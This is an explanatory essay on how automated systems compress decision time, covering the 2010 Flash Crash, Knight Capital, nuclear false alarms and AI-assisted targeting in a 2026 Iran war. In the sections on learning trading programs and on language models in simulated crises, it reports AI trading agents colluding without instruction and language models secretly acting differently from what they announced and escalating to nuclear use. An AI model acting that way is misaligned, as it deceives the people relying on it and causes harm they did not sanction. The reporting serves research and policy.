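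In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, on American charges of helping to cause the crash. He had used a program for spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. On the day of the crash the program's orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of all offers to sell E-minis, according to a court order described by Hedgeweek. James Moser, who oversaw the CFTC's work on the 2010 report, said in Treasury & Risk's *Trading Abuses Go Unpunished* (2015) that his investigators had the complete record of orders but never looked for spoofing.

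Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, re-examined the 2010 crash and supported the regulators' original account. They thought it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash, in a passage quoted by FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*. The timing gives this view some support, since Sarao's program cancelled its orders at 2.40 pm, a minute before the steep fall began. In November 2016 he agreed to pay more than $38 million and admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders on the day of the crash, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). The paper's conclusion and his admission can both be true, because his orders could have helped make the market fragile without causing the crash.

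The regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation and almost five years to charge Sarao, and scholars were still arguing after that. The Chicago safeguard took effect within seconds because it only had to detect that the price was about to move too far, whatever the reason.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Two years later, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost control of its own software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm installed new code in July 2012 on the eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The new code reused a software switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete,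 and had not tested the function again.

A technician forgot to copy the new code to one server, and nobody checked his work. On 1 August, between about 8.01 and the market's opening at 9.30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the order-routing software and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff did not usually read them.

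The eighth server then kept sending orders because it received no signal that a customer's order was already filled. It turned 212 small orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Senior staff could see a huge position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected that limit to any system that could stop the orders. Its engineers tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which switched on the old function there as well.

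Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders and eventually lost over $460 million, or about $10 million per minute. As in Wiener's bottle factory, the loss grew with the delay, but slowly enough that people could have prevented most of it. Someone could have disconnected the system within five minutes, and staff who acted on the emails would have had almost an hour and a half before trading began. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for when its technology staff should disconnect a faulty system.

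An SEC rule adopted in November 2010 already required brokers to have automatic checks to block erroneous orders and orders beyond a set financial limit. It took effect in stages from July 2011. Knight's compliance staff reviewed the firm's controls and judged them adequate without considering that the order router might fail. When leftover test data cost the firm nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, it fixed that fault without looking for others. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

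### Price swings too brief for anyone to stop

The most cited claim that markets have escaped human control comes from *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2013). A 2012 preprint, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, describes the method. The researchers searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for cases in which a price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8 per cent, all in under 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 cases, or about a dozen per trading day.

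The researchers compared the duration of these events with human reaction times. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to notice that her king is in checkmate, and most people need about a second to notice a danger and act on it. The sizes of events lasting more than a second followed a power law, a pattern in which large moves are rarer than small ones by a fixed proportion. Price changes over longer periods also follow a power law. When the researchers included shorter events, the pattern broke down, starting at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 milliseconds for upward spikes. They concluded that below these durations people no longer take part and machines alone set the price.

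Their model explains why machines alone might be more erratic. N traders each watch the last m price moves and use whichever of their strategies has worked best lately. There are about 2^(m+1) really different strategies, and what matters is their number per trader:

η = 2^(m+1) / N

When η is above 1, traders seldom share a strategy and their orders tend to offset one another. When it is below 1, they crowd into the same strategies and buy or sell together. Programs that must act within milliseconds have to be simple and can't use much history, so m is small. If m is 3, there are only 16 strategies, and 160 traders would average ten per strategy. Price swings grow in proportion to N in a crowded market, but only with the square root of N in an uncrowded one. Quadrupling the number of traders would therefore quadruple the swings in a crowded market but only double them in an uncrowded one.

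Golub and colleagues traced 68 per cent of 5,140 of these crashes and spikes, from four very volatile months, to intermarket sweep orders, which let a trader run through all the offers on one exchange without first looking for better prices elsewhere. American rules protected only the best price on each exchange, so a big order could push through the worse ones behind it. In October 2008, for example, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6 per cent in under 400 milliseconds, and 57 of the 58 trades were intermarket sweep orders. Johnson and colleagues thought a faulty market rule was an unlikely cause because upward spikes were as common as crashes, but the rule that Golub and colleagues identified could produce both.

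Henrichs and colleagues counted 526 such events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, using 100 heavily traded stocks in each year. A third of the 2021 total fell on one day in January, during a rush to buy shares that other investors had bet against. Just before a typical event, the gap between the best buying and selling prices widened, a sign that few people were ready to trade. Most events came soon after the official opening or close, when traders cancel many orders. The researchers think brief shortages of orders are the main cause, whether a person or a program sets one off.

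These criticisms weaken the idea that machines created a new kind of market, but not the basic observation that no person could have intervened in any of these events. The paper's suggested link to the 2008 financial crisis is even weaker. Bank shares had the most events, but they were also among the most volatile shares of those years for ordinary reasons.

The harm was also small. The average event that Golub and colleagues studied moved one share's price by about 2.5 per cent and lasted 0.4 seconds. The Flash Crash lasted hundreds of times longer and did far more damage, because it spread from futures to funds and shares while the firms that might have bought were withdrawing from the market.

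### The repairs and how they performed

Regulators and exchanges made most of their repairs within three years of the crash.

| Repair | When | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling bad trades | 6 May 2010, with clearer rules from 10 September | Undoes trades at absurd prices |
| Pauses for single stocks | 10 June 2010, extended 10 September | Stopped trading for five minutes after a 10 per cent move within five minutes |
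| Pre-trade risk checks | Adopted November 2010, in force from July 2011 | Make brokers block faulty or oversized orders |
| Price bands for single stocks | Approved 2012, phased in from April 2013 | Reject trades too far from the recent average price, with a pause if the price stays at the edge |
| Lower market-wide circuit breakers | April 2013 | Stop all share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent, and again at 13 per cent; close the market for the day at 20 per cent |
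| Consolidated audit trail | Ordered July 2012, first share reports June 2020 | Records every order and who placed it, across all exchanges |

Cancelling trades was the quickest and crudest fix. On the evening of the crash, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2.40 pm levels. An investor who had sold at 59 per cent below the 2.40 pm price got nothing back. According to MarketWatch's reprint, many firms told regulators that they were less willing to trade in a crisis if they didn't know which of their trades would stand, so later rules set the standards for cancelling trades in advance.

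Price bands are an improvement because they prevent the bad trade. Their first severe test came on 24 August 2015, when American shares plunged at the opening after a slump in China. Exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 stocks and funds. Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, whose shares represent a basket of other shares. Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. They could not do this safely that morning because many funds were paused and many shares had opened late. The prices of some large funds fell by about a third for a few minutes, although the shares they held had fallen much less. The pauses had blocked the trades that would have corrected the prices. Exchanges later changed how a paused security reopens.

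The market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. It worked as designed each time, but on 16 March the index still closed 12 per cent lower. A pause helps when buyers are briefly absent, but in March 2020 investors were reacting to bad news that had not improved when trading resumed 15 minutes later. In April 2025, after the United States announced sweeping tariffs, the index lost more than 10 per cent in two days without reaching the 7 per cent limit on either day.

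Safeguards can also fail. In June 2024 a fault in the system that publishes the price bands disrupted trading in dozens of stocks, and shares in the holding company Berkshire Hathaway worth over $600,000 each appeared to trade at about $185. The New York Stock Exchange had to cancel the trades, using the oldest and crudest remedy to correct a failure in one of the newer ones.

### Trading programs that learn

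People wrote the rules for the programs involved in the 2010 and 2012 failures. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the British financial system, warned about programs that work out their own rules. It worried that firms relying on similar AI models could take the same positions and then all sell at once. It also thought that a model might learn that it profits from market stress and act to cause more of it, or that models might collude without anyone intending it.

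The first of these worries is the crowding in Johnson's model, with a different cause. Fast programs crowded into the same strategies because they were simple. Even very sophisticated AI models can do the same if hundreds of firms rent the same few, because crowding depends on the number of different strategies per trader. Circuit breakers should work about as well against this kind of selling as against any other, because it moves the price, which is what triggers them.

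Collusion would be harder to catch. The economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated markets in which trading programs learn by trial and error. They found that the programs can learn to earn more than competition would allow, even though they don't communicate and nobody has told them to collude. A group of such programs might cost other investors a little on every trade for years and never set off a trading pause. Existing law is also poorly suited to these programs, since spoofing depends on a trader's intention to cancel an order, and a program that finds the same trick by trial and error may have no human intention behind it. Regulators would have to search records of who placed which orders to find such behaviour, and Moser's investigators had such records in 2010 and still missed the spoofing.

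### Why the repairs were possible

Exchanges and regulators made markets safer by agreeing on limits in advance and letting machines enforce them to cap the damage, rather than by learning to react in milliseconds. They could do this because everyone can see a share's price. A large enough jump in it is a sign of trouble whatever the cause, so nobody had to agree on what had gone wrong before acting.

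Pausing a market also does little harm. Most investors can wait five minutes to sell a share, and no rival gains from the wait as long as every exchange pauses together. On the day of the crash, the exchanges did not all pause together, and Accenture's shares fell to a cent. The SEC could fix that because it had authority over every American stock exchange, and it approved the first coordinated pauses 35 days after the crash. It had no authority over E-mini futures, which the CFTC regulates, so the two agencies had to investigate together.

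Exchanges can reverse a trade because it is mostly an entry in a ledger, which they can delete the same evening, before people have relied on it. But they let most of Knight's trades stand because the people on the other side had traded in good faith, so Knight bore the loss.

Even with all these advantages, the repairs that needed long cooperation were slow. The exchanges had to agree on who would build the consolidated audit trail, who would pay for it and how to protect its data. Brokers first reported share orders to it ten years after the crash that had shown why regulators needed it.

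## Nuclear warning and the minutes left for a decision

Nobody can call back a nuclear missile. According to NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear risks, an American president learns at his first nuclear briefing that a launch order goes out within minutes and that he cannot undo it if the alarm proves false. People therefore have to catch a false alarm before he gives the order, and they have little time because a missile launched from Russia reaches the United States in about 30 minutes.

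### From the satellite to the president

American satellites watch for the heat of rocket engines, and ground radars pick up the missiles themselves some minutes later. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated a run of false alarms, describes the two methods as a cross-check on each other. In the system they examined, officers at four command posts, including the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, compared the data and held a telephone conference when they could not dismiss a report. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a second conference brought in senior figures such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a third would have brought in the president.

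The US president can decide how to respond to a nuclear attack without anyone's agreement. Advisers assess the incoming attack, the head of US Strategic Command explains the options for retaliation, and the president chooses (Congressional Research Service, 2021). A military aide always near him carries the "football", a case with communications equipment and a book of prepared war plans. Neither the military nor Congress can overrule his decision (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

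A timeline by Global Zero (2020), which campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons, covers the first minutes of a Russian attack. The National Security Archive (2019), a Washington institute that publishes declassified records, supplies a figure for the end of the process. A 1975 RAND report estimated that American missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. Together with the 30-minute flight time, these figures give a rough schedule:

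| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Russia launches its missiles |
| 1 | An American satellite detects the exhaust and alerts the command posts |
| 4 | Warning teams must report no, medium or high confidence in the attack |
| 4 to 23 | Officers assess the data and brief the president, who decides |
| 23 | Last moment for a decision if the missiles are to get away in time |
| 30 | Russian warheads land |

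The president gets only a small part of the 19 minutes, in the middle. In 1979 Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, estimated it at three to seven minutes. A missile from a submarine near the coast would leave even less time. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes how Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, heard on 3 October 1979 that a submarine off Oregon had fired a missile. He wondered how to use the "remaining four or five minutes". A radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

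### Why missiles on land set the deadline

Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads arrive. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) explains why the pressure to do this comes mostly from missiles in underground silos. Submarines on patrol are very hard to find, and bombers can take off and wait. Silo missiles cannot move, so the president has to fire them before a large attack arrives or expect to lose them.

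The deadline is therefore partly a choice. A small attack would leave the United States with hundreds of silo missiles, and its submarines could still retaliate after a large one. Several administrations have planned not to rely on launching on warning, according to Chambers and colleagues, who still advise keeping the option because a Russian leader sure of destroying the missiles on the ground might be more tempted to strike first.

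Critics of the option fear a launch in response to a false alarm. In the markets, losses grew while people were slow to respond, but with a nuclear warning, a quick response to bad information would itself be the disaster. The people in the chain therefore need enough time to find out that the information is bad.

### The false attack of November 1979

Early on 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack, with more than 200 submarine missiles on the way. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the episode to Carter in a memo included in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). A simulated attack, meant for testing, had entered the live warning system. But the satellites and some of the radars also sent their data directly to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Within a minute, officers there noticed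 that the sensors were working normally and had detected nothing. According to Brown, a second-level conference judged the alarm false in less than six minutes.

By then ten fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had left without him. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) includes an account of the night by Robert Gates, later defense secretary. In his telling, Odom woke Brzezinski to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to retaliate. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed no launches.

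Accounts of the incident still conflict. The popular explanation is that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because test software had somehow fed its output into the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, writes that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level.

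The most important disagreement is about time. Another National Security Archive posting reports that eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. That is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes. The difference matters because either interval would use up most or all of the time Brzezinski thought the president had.

NORAD then barred anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without giving notice. Seven months later, on 3 June 1980, the system failed in a different way. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message in the format of a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers soon rejected the warning because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no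 sensible pattern and different command posts saw different attacks. Afterwards NORAD removed the missile numbers from the test message. Brown warned Carter that some other fault might well cause another false alert.

### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow. Tension was high, with the United States about to deploy new missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). A Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch, then four more. The usual explanation is that the system mistook sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket exhaust.

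Petrov decided the alarm was false. According to Physics Today, he later said a real American attack would have begun with a barrage rather than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites. He considered the ground radars more reliable, and they picked up nothing in the minutes that followed.

The claim that Petrov saved the world is less well established than the facts of the alarm, because it depends on his superiors being ready to launch on a satellite warning. Soviet planners had built their forces to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived, so his superiors would probably have made further checks if he had passed on the false alarm. Nobody can be sure that frightened leaders would have kept to their plans, though. Petrov's judgement was sound either way, and he does not seem to have claimed that he saved the world.

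### What eighty years without nuclear war prove

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is weaker evidence that the safeguards work than it may seem. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year, the chance of getting through 80 years without one would still have been about 45 per cent. At 3.7 per cent a year, it would have been about 5 per cent. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) adds that this record, too, comes only from survivors.

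The history of individual alarms is better evidence. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 first-level conferences about possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980. Only four alarms in that period led to a second-level conference, and none led to a conference with the president. The senators concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980. Chambers and colleagues likewise write that officials correctly identified every past false missile warning before it required a decision by the president. The system gave officers separate sensors to compare and a series of people to consult, so their record was not simply luck.

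The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have ended worse if they had come during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. On 15 March 1980, 80 days before the chip failed, Soviet submarines fired four missiles in a training exercise, and one looked threatening enough to cause a second-level conference. If the two events had coincided, satellites would have detected real launches while the screens showed a false attack. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, thought the safeguards had also weakened in the late 1970s, when American war plans began to include launching under attack.

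False warnings during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 did not lead to a launch. So the safeguards have caught single faults, at least once in very dangerous conditions. There is much less evidence about how they would cope with several faults at once.

### Measures that bought time

The most useful measure was to put missiles where an enemy could not destroy them. A president with submarines at sea can wait to see whether any warheads explode and still be able to retaliate, without needing faster sensors or wiser advisers. For the same reason, Chambers and colleagues recommend protecting the communications that carry the president's orders. A president who expects to lose contact with his forces may feel he has to act at once.

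The Soviet Union protected its ability to retaliate with a more troubling system, Perimeter, developed in the 1980s. It allowed a few officers in a deep bunker to launch a retaliatory strike if they had lost contact with the leadership and nuclear weapons were exploding. Leaders who trusted Perimeter had less reason to fire on a warning alone, but it left the final human check to those officers, who would have had nobody to consult.

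Better communication gives people time to ask questions. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1976 they agreed on standard urgent messages about nuclear incidents. The hotline agreement remains in force, but a hotline helps only if leaders use it and believe what they hear. After the 1979 false alarm, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and the administration called his message inaccurate and unacceptable.

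Arms limits make a successful surprise attack harder, and inspections give each side less reason to assume the worst. This protection has weakened since 2023, when Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The treaty, which allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

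Pledges to keep people in control have spread. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. By August 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had made some form of this commitment, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. The Biden–Xi understanding is a political statement with no means of inspection, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that there is still no way to verify that an advanced model will not make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

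The pledges also cover only the last step. A government can keep them and still use AI in a decision-support system, software that gathers information and proposes or ranks actions for a person to approve or reject. A president with five minutes to decide could hardly check the system's work and would be especially prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

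### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test what large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, would recommend in a nuclear crisis. Payne had three of them, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn a model predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

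The models fired tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in a limited area, in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule turned a lesser choice into a full strike. A forum critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, complains that Payne sometimes glosses over the difference between choosing all-out war and reaching it by accident.

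Jensen and colleagues found much more restraint. They gave eight models 151 crisis and arms-control scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. The models recommended threatening to use them 8 to 22 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

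Part of the gap between the studies arises because each of Payne's games contained about 31 choices. If each choice were independent, a model that used nuclear weapons in 1.9 per cent of its choices, the highest rate Jensen and colleagues found, would use them at least once in about 45 per cent of games that long. The rest of the gap probably comes from the setting, since Payne's models faced an opponent and could lose, while the others answered a single multiple-choice question.

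The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. The models chose nuclear threats or use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because real nuclear doctrines differ too. They had no human answers to compare with the models' answers.

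Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, think the alarm about such results is premature. They ran a 14-day war game with eight countries, all played by one small model. Instructing the model to reason privately about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent, and making its output less random cut the score by 48 per cent. Both changes are easy to make, though the countries still escalated somewhat. If one added instruction can reduce escalation this much, a careless or hostile one might increase it.

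Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to treating games between models as evidence about real crises. They argue that war games exist to study human judgement, and that a game without people provides data only about the models. They also think the models' escalation is unsurprising, because published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than backing down or accepting defeat. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* is more hopeful that simulations can test strategic theories, provided that people still make the decision.

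The objection is correct that the games don't predict how a government's own system would behave, since that system would have different instructions and information, and its users would not be trying to win a game. But its advice could still be unreliable. An official who receives a recommendation needs to know whether the same model would have given a different one a moment later, and checking that takes some of the few minutes available.

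Von Neumann expected nuclear weapons to leave too little time for a considered response. Governments made these weapons safer mainly by giving leaders more time to decide, above all by hiding enough missiles at sea that no president has to answer an attack before it lands. Financial exchanges could let machines respond instead, because a needless pause in trading does little harm. It also helped that the nuclear deadline stayed the same for decades. A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to arrive, as it did in 1980.

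## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American commanders set their own deadlines, unlike in a nuclear alert, where an incoming missile limits the time to decide. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, using a software platform called the Maven Smart System to help choose and sort them. One of the buildings they hit was a primary school with children inside.

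Maven is a decision-support system, and officers still have to approve each strike, so it falls largely outside the treaty talks on autonomous weapons. Their approval protects civilians only if they have the time and information to reject a strike.

### From data to strike

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to pick out objects in drone footage that its analysts had no time to watch. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took its place. The steps below follow *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) is the source for the ranking of targets and the review of damage.

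| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Fusing data | Puts satellite and drone images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map | Supply and update the underlying records |
| Flagging objects | Draws a yellow box around anything that looks like a target | Confirm or reject the label |
| Ranking targets | Lists targets by type and strategic importance | Decide which ones to pursue |
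| Matching weapons | Ranks available aircraft and missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike | Pick an option |
| Strike | Passes on the order and shows the result | Approve the attack |
| Damage review | Goes through damage reports and produces a new target list | Decide whether to strike again |

Much of the time saved comes from combining data from different sources. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. They moved information by hand between eight or nine systems, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. By 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding Maven data from 179 sources.

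An official at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery said language models had increased targeting speed fivefold, on top of a tenfold increase from image recognition. The language model in Maven was Anthropic's Claude. In early 2026 the Pentagon moved to exclude the company, which had refused to drop contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic has challenged the exclusion in court.

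The best-known measurement of the whole system comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023–24. Using Maven, about 20 people from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. CSIS calls the first day's 1,000 targets in Iran a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Klare reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by US forces in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. None of these figures measures how often the system produces the right target.

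### A school on former military land

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood in Minab, in southern Iran, on land that had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. By 2016, the school had its own entrance and a fence separated it from the base, according to Straight Arrow News. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Anyone could buy these images, and the school had a website.

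Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children and 14 teachers died. But Drop Site News reporters, who interviewed parents, teachers and rescuers, counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026).

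The fullest published findings come from the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of three independent experts. For their September 2026 report, which also covers the Iranian government's killing of protesters, they interviewed 73 witnesses and studied satellite images, video and photographs. Iran did not let them into the country, and UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026) includes their warning that the findings cover only part of what happened.

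The experts concluded that the US missiles hit their intended target. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that they ruled out a stray missile and spillover from an attack on the neighbouring base. They found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, they said the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site.

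The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. It accused American forces of recklessness, for striking "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", but did not accuse them of intending to kill children. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require, and the findings are not legally binding. The White House replied that the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, had accomplished nothing for human rights, and the State Department gave the report no credibility. President Trump had at first blamed Iran for the strike, without offering evidence.

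### What officials have said anonymously

The UN experts could judge the strike from outside but could not see how the school got onto the target list. Nearly everything known about that comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. Some of them took part in the Pentagon's investigation, which remains unpublished. Their accounts are consistent with the satellite images and mostly with one another, but outsiders cannot check them, and people close to a failure may want to spread the blame.

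According to officials who spoke to Bloomberg, an intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a system that was not connected to the main database from which the military draws its targets. That database still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Like Wiener's ataxia patient, the planners could act but did not receive the information they needed to correct the error.

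In late February 2026 the administration wanted an opening attack that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. The Guard's navy was high on Central Command's target list. Staff loaded the Minab site into Maven along with many others, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Staff had needed hours to prepare such lists in earlier conflicts, but Maven did much of that work in several minutes.

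Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, according to the same officials, but the Los Angeles Times could not establish why. Palantir's spokesperson said that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data, but said that users often come to understand a tool differently from how the contract describes it.

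Sources told CNN in July that the Pentagon's targeting systems carried warnings that some Iranian records were out of date and needed review, according to a summary by Straight Arrow News. They said senior commanders approved some strikes based on those records anyway. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" as they rushed to build target lists, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

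In Bloomberg's account, people trusted software to give a warning it was not designed to give, while in CNN's, the systems gave a warning and people overrode it. Both accounts could be true, since an older database may hold a warning that planners working in Maven never see, or that commanders see and their staff do not. Better software would help with the failure Bloomberg describes, but it would do little about a commander who has decided not to wait.

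Officials also described a missing safeguard. After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, the Pentagon built up teams to reduce civilian harm. Before an attack, these teams could map who lived and worked near a target and look for less dangerous ways to strike it. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the administration ended the programme in 2025. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one, though the command later refilled a handful of posts for the Iran campaign.

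Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site. The rules did not require a review, although reviews had become routine in recent years, and planners had chosen to leave the team out. The officials were unsure whether a review would have raised doubts about the site. The school's painted walls and play markings were visible in commercial images, so a reviewer who looked at a recent one would have had a good chance of noticing them.

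### Human error and automation bias

In March officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they called "human error in wartime". RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* agrees, blaming faulty historical data and careless intelligence work, probably made worse by the cuts to civilian protection. It argues that commanders, analysts and technicians must answer for the strike. But Klare describes a preliminary Central Command assessment that the site was added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

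On the published evidence, the original mistake was human. Maven passed on a wrong record that people had failed to correct for years; it did not misidentify a playground as a parade ground. Palantir could therefore be right that its software worked as intended, just as the fast traders of 2010 behaved normally while the market crashed. But an institution can fail even when every part works as designed, if each part relies on another to do the checking.

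Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. People may follow a wrong recommendation or, as the officials in Bloomberg's report described, they may overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

Laboratory evidence for both forms dates back to at least 1999, when the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. Some had an automated aid that was highly reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce an event, these students missed it much more often than students who had no aid. Some also followed the aid's instructions when reliable instruments showed that those instructions were wrong. The students had no lives at stake, but trained military crews have made similar mistakes. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile crew shot down a British Tornado jet, killing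 both men aboard, after the crew's system wrongly classified the jet as an incoming missile.

Nilza Amaral of the British think tank Chatham House fears that approving targets could become "a mere formality". Commentators quickly compared the Iran campaign with Israel's earlier use of AI targeting in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing anonymous intelligence officers, reported that officers there had spent about 20 seconds checking each person marked as a militant by a program called Lavender, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists.

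No comparable figure exists for how long officers spent on each target in Iran. The evidence that automation bias contributed to the Minab strike therefore consists of a few officials' recollections, supported by psychologists' findings in other settings. If CNN is correct that commanders ignored a warning in their own targeting systems, that is evidence against automation bias, because it means they trusted those systems too little.

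### How many people it takes to check

A rate of 1,000 strikes a day means one every 86 seconds on average. If someone who had no part in proposing a target spent 30 minutes checking it, 1,000 checks would take 500 hours. Keeping up would require about 21 reviewers on duty at all times, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts.

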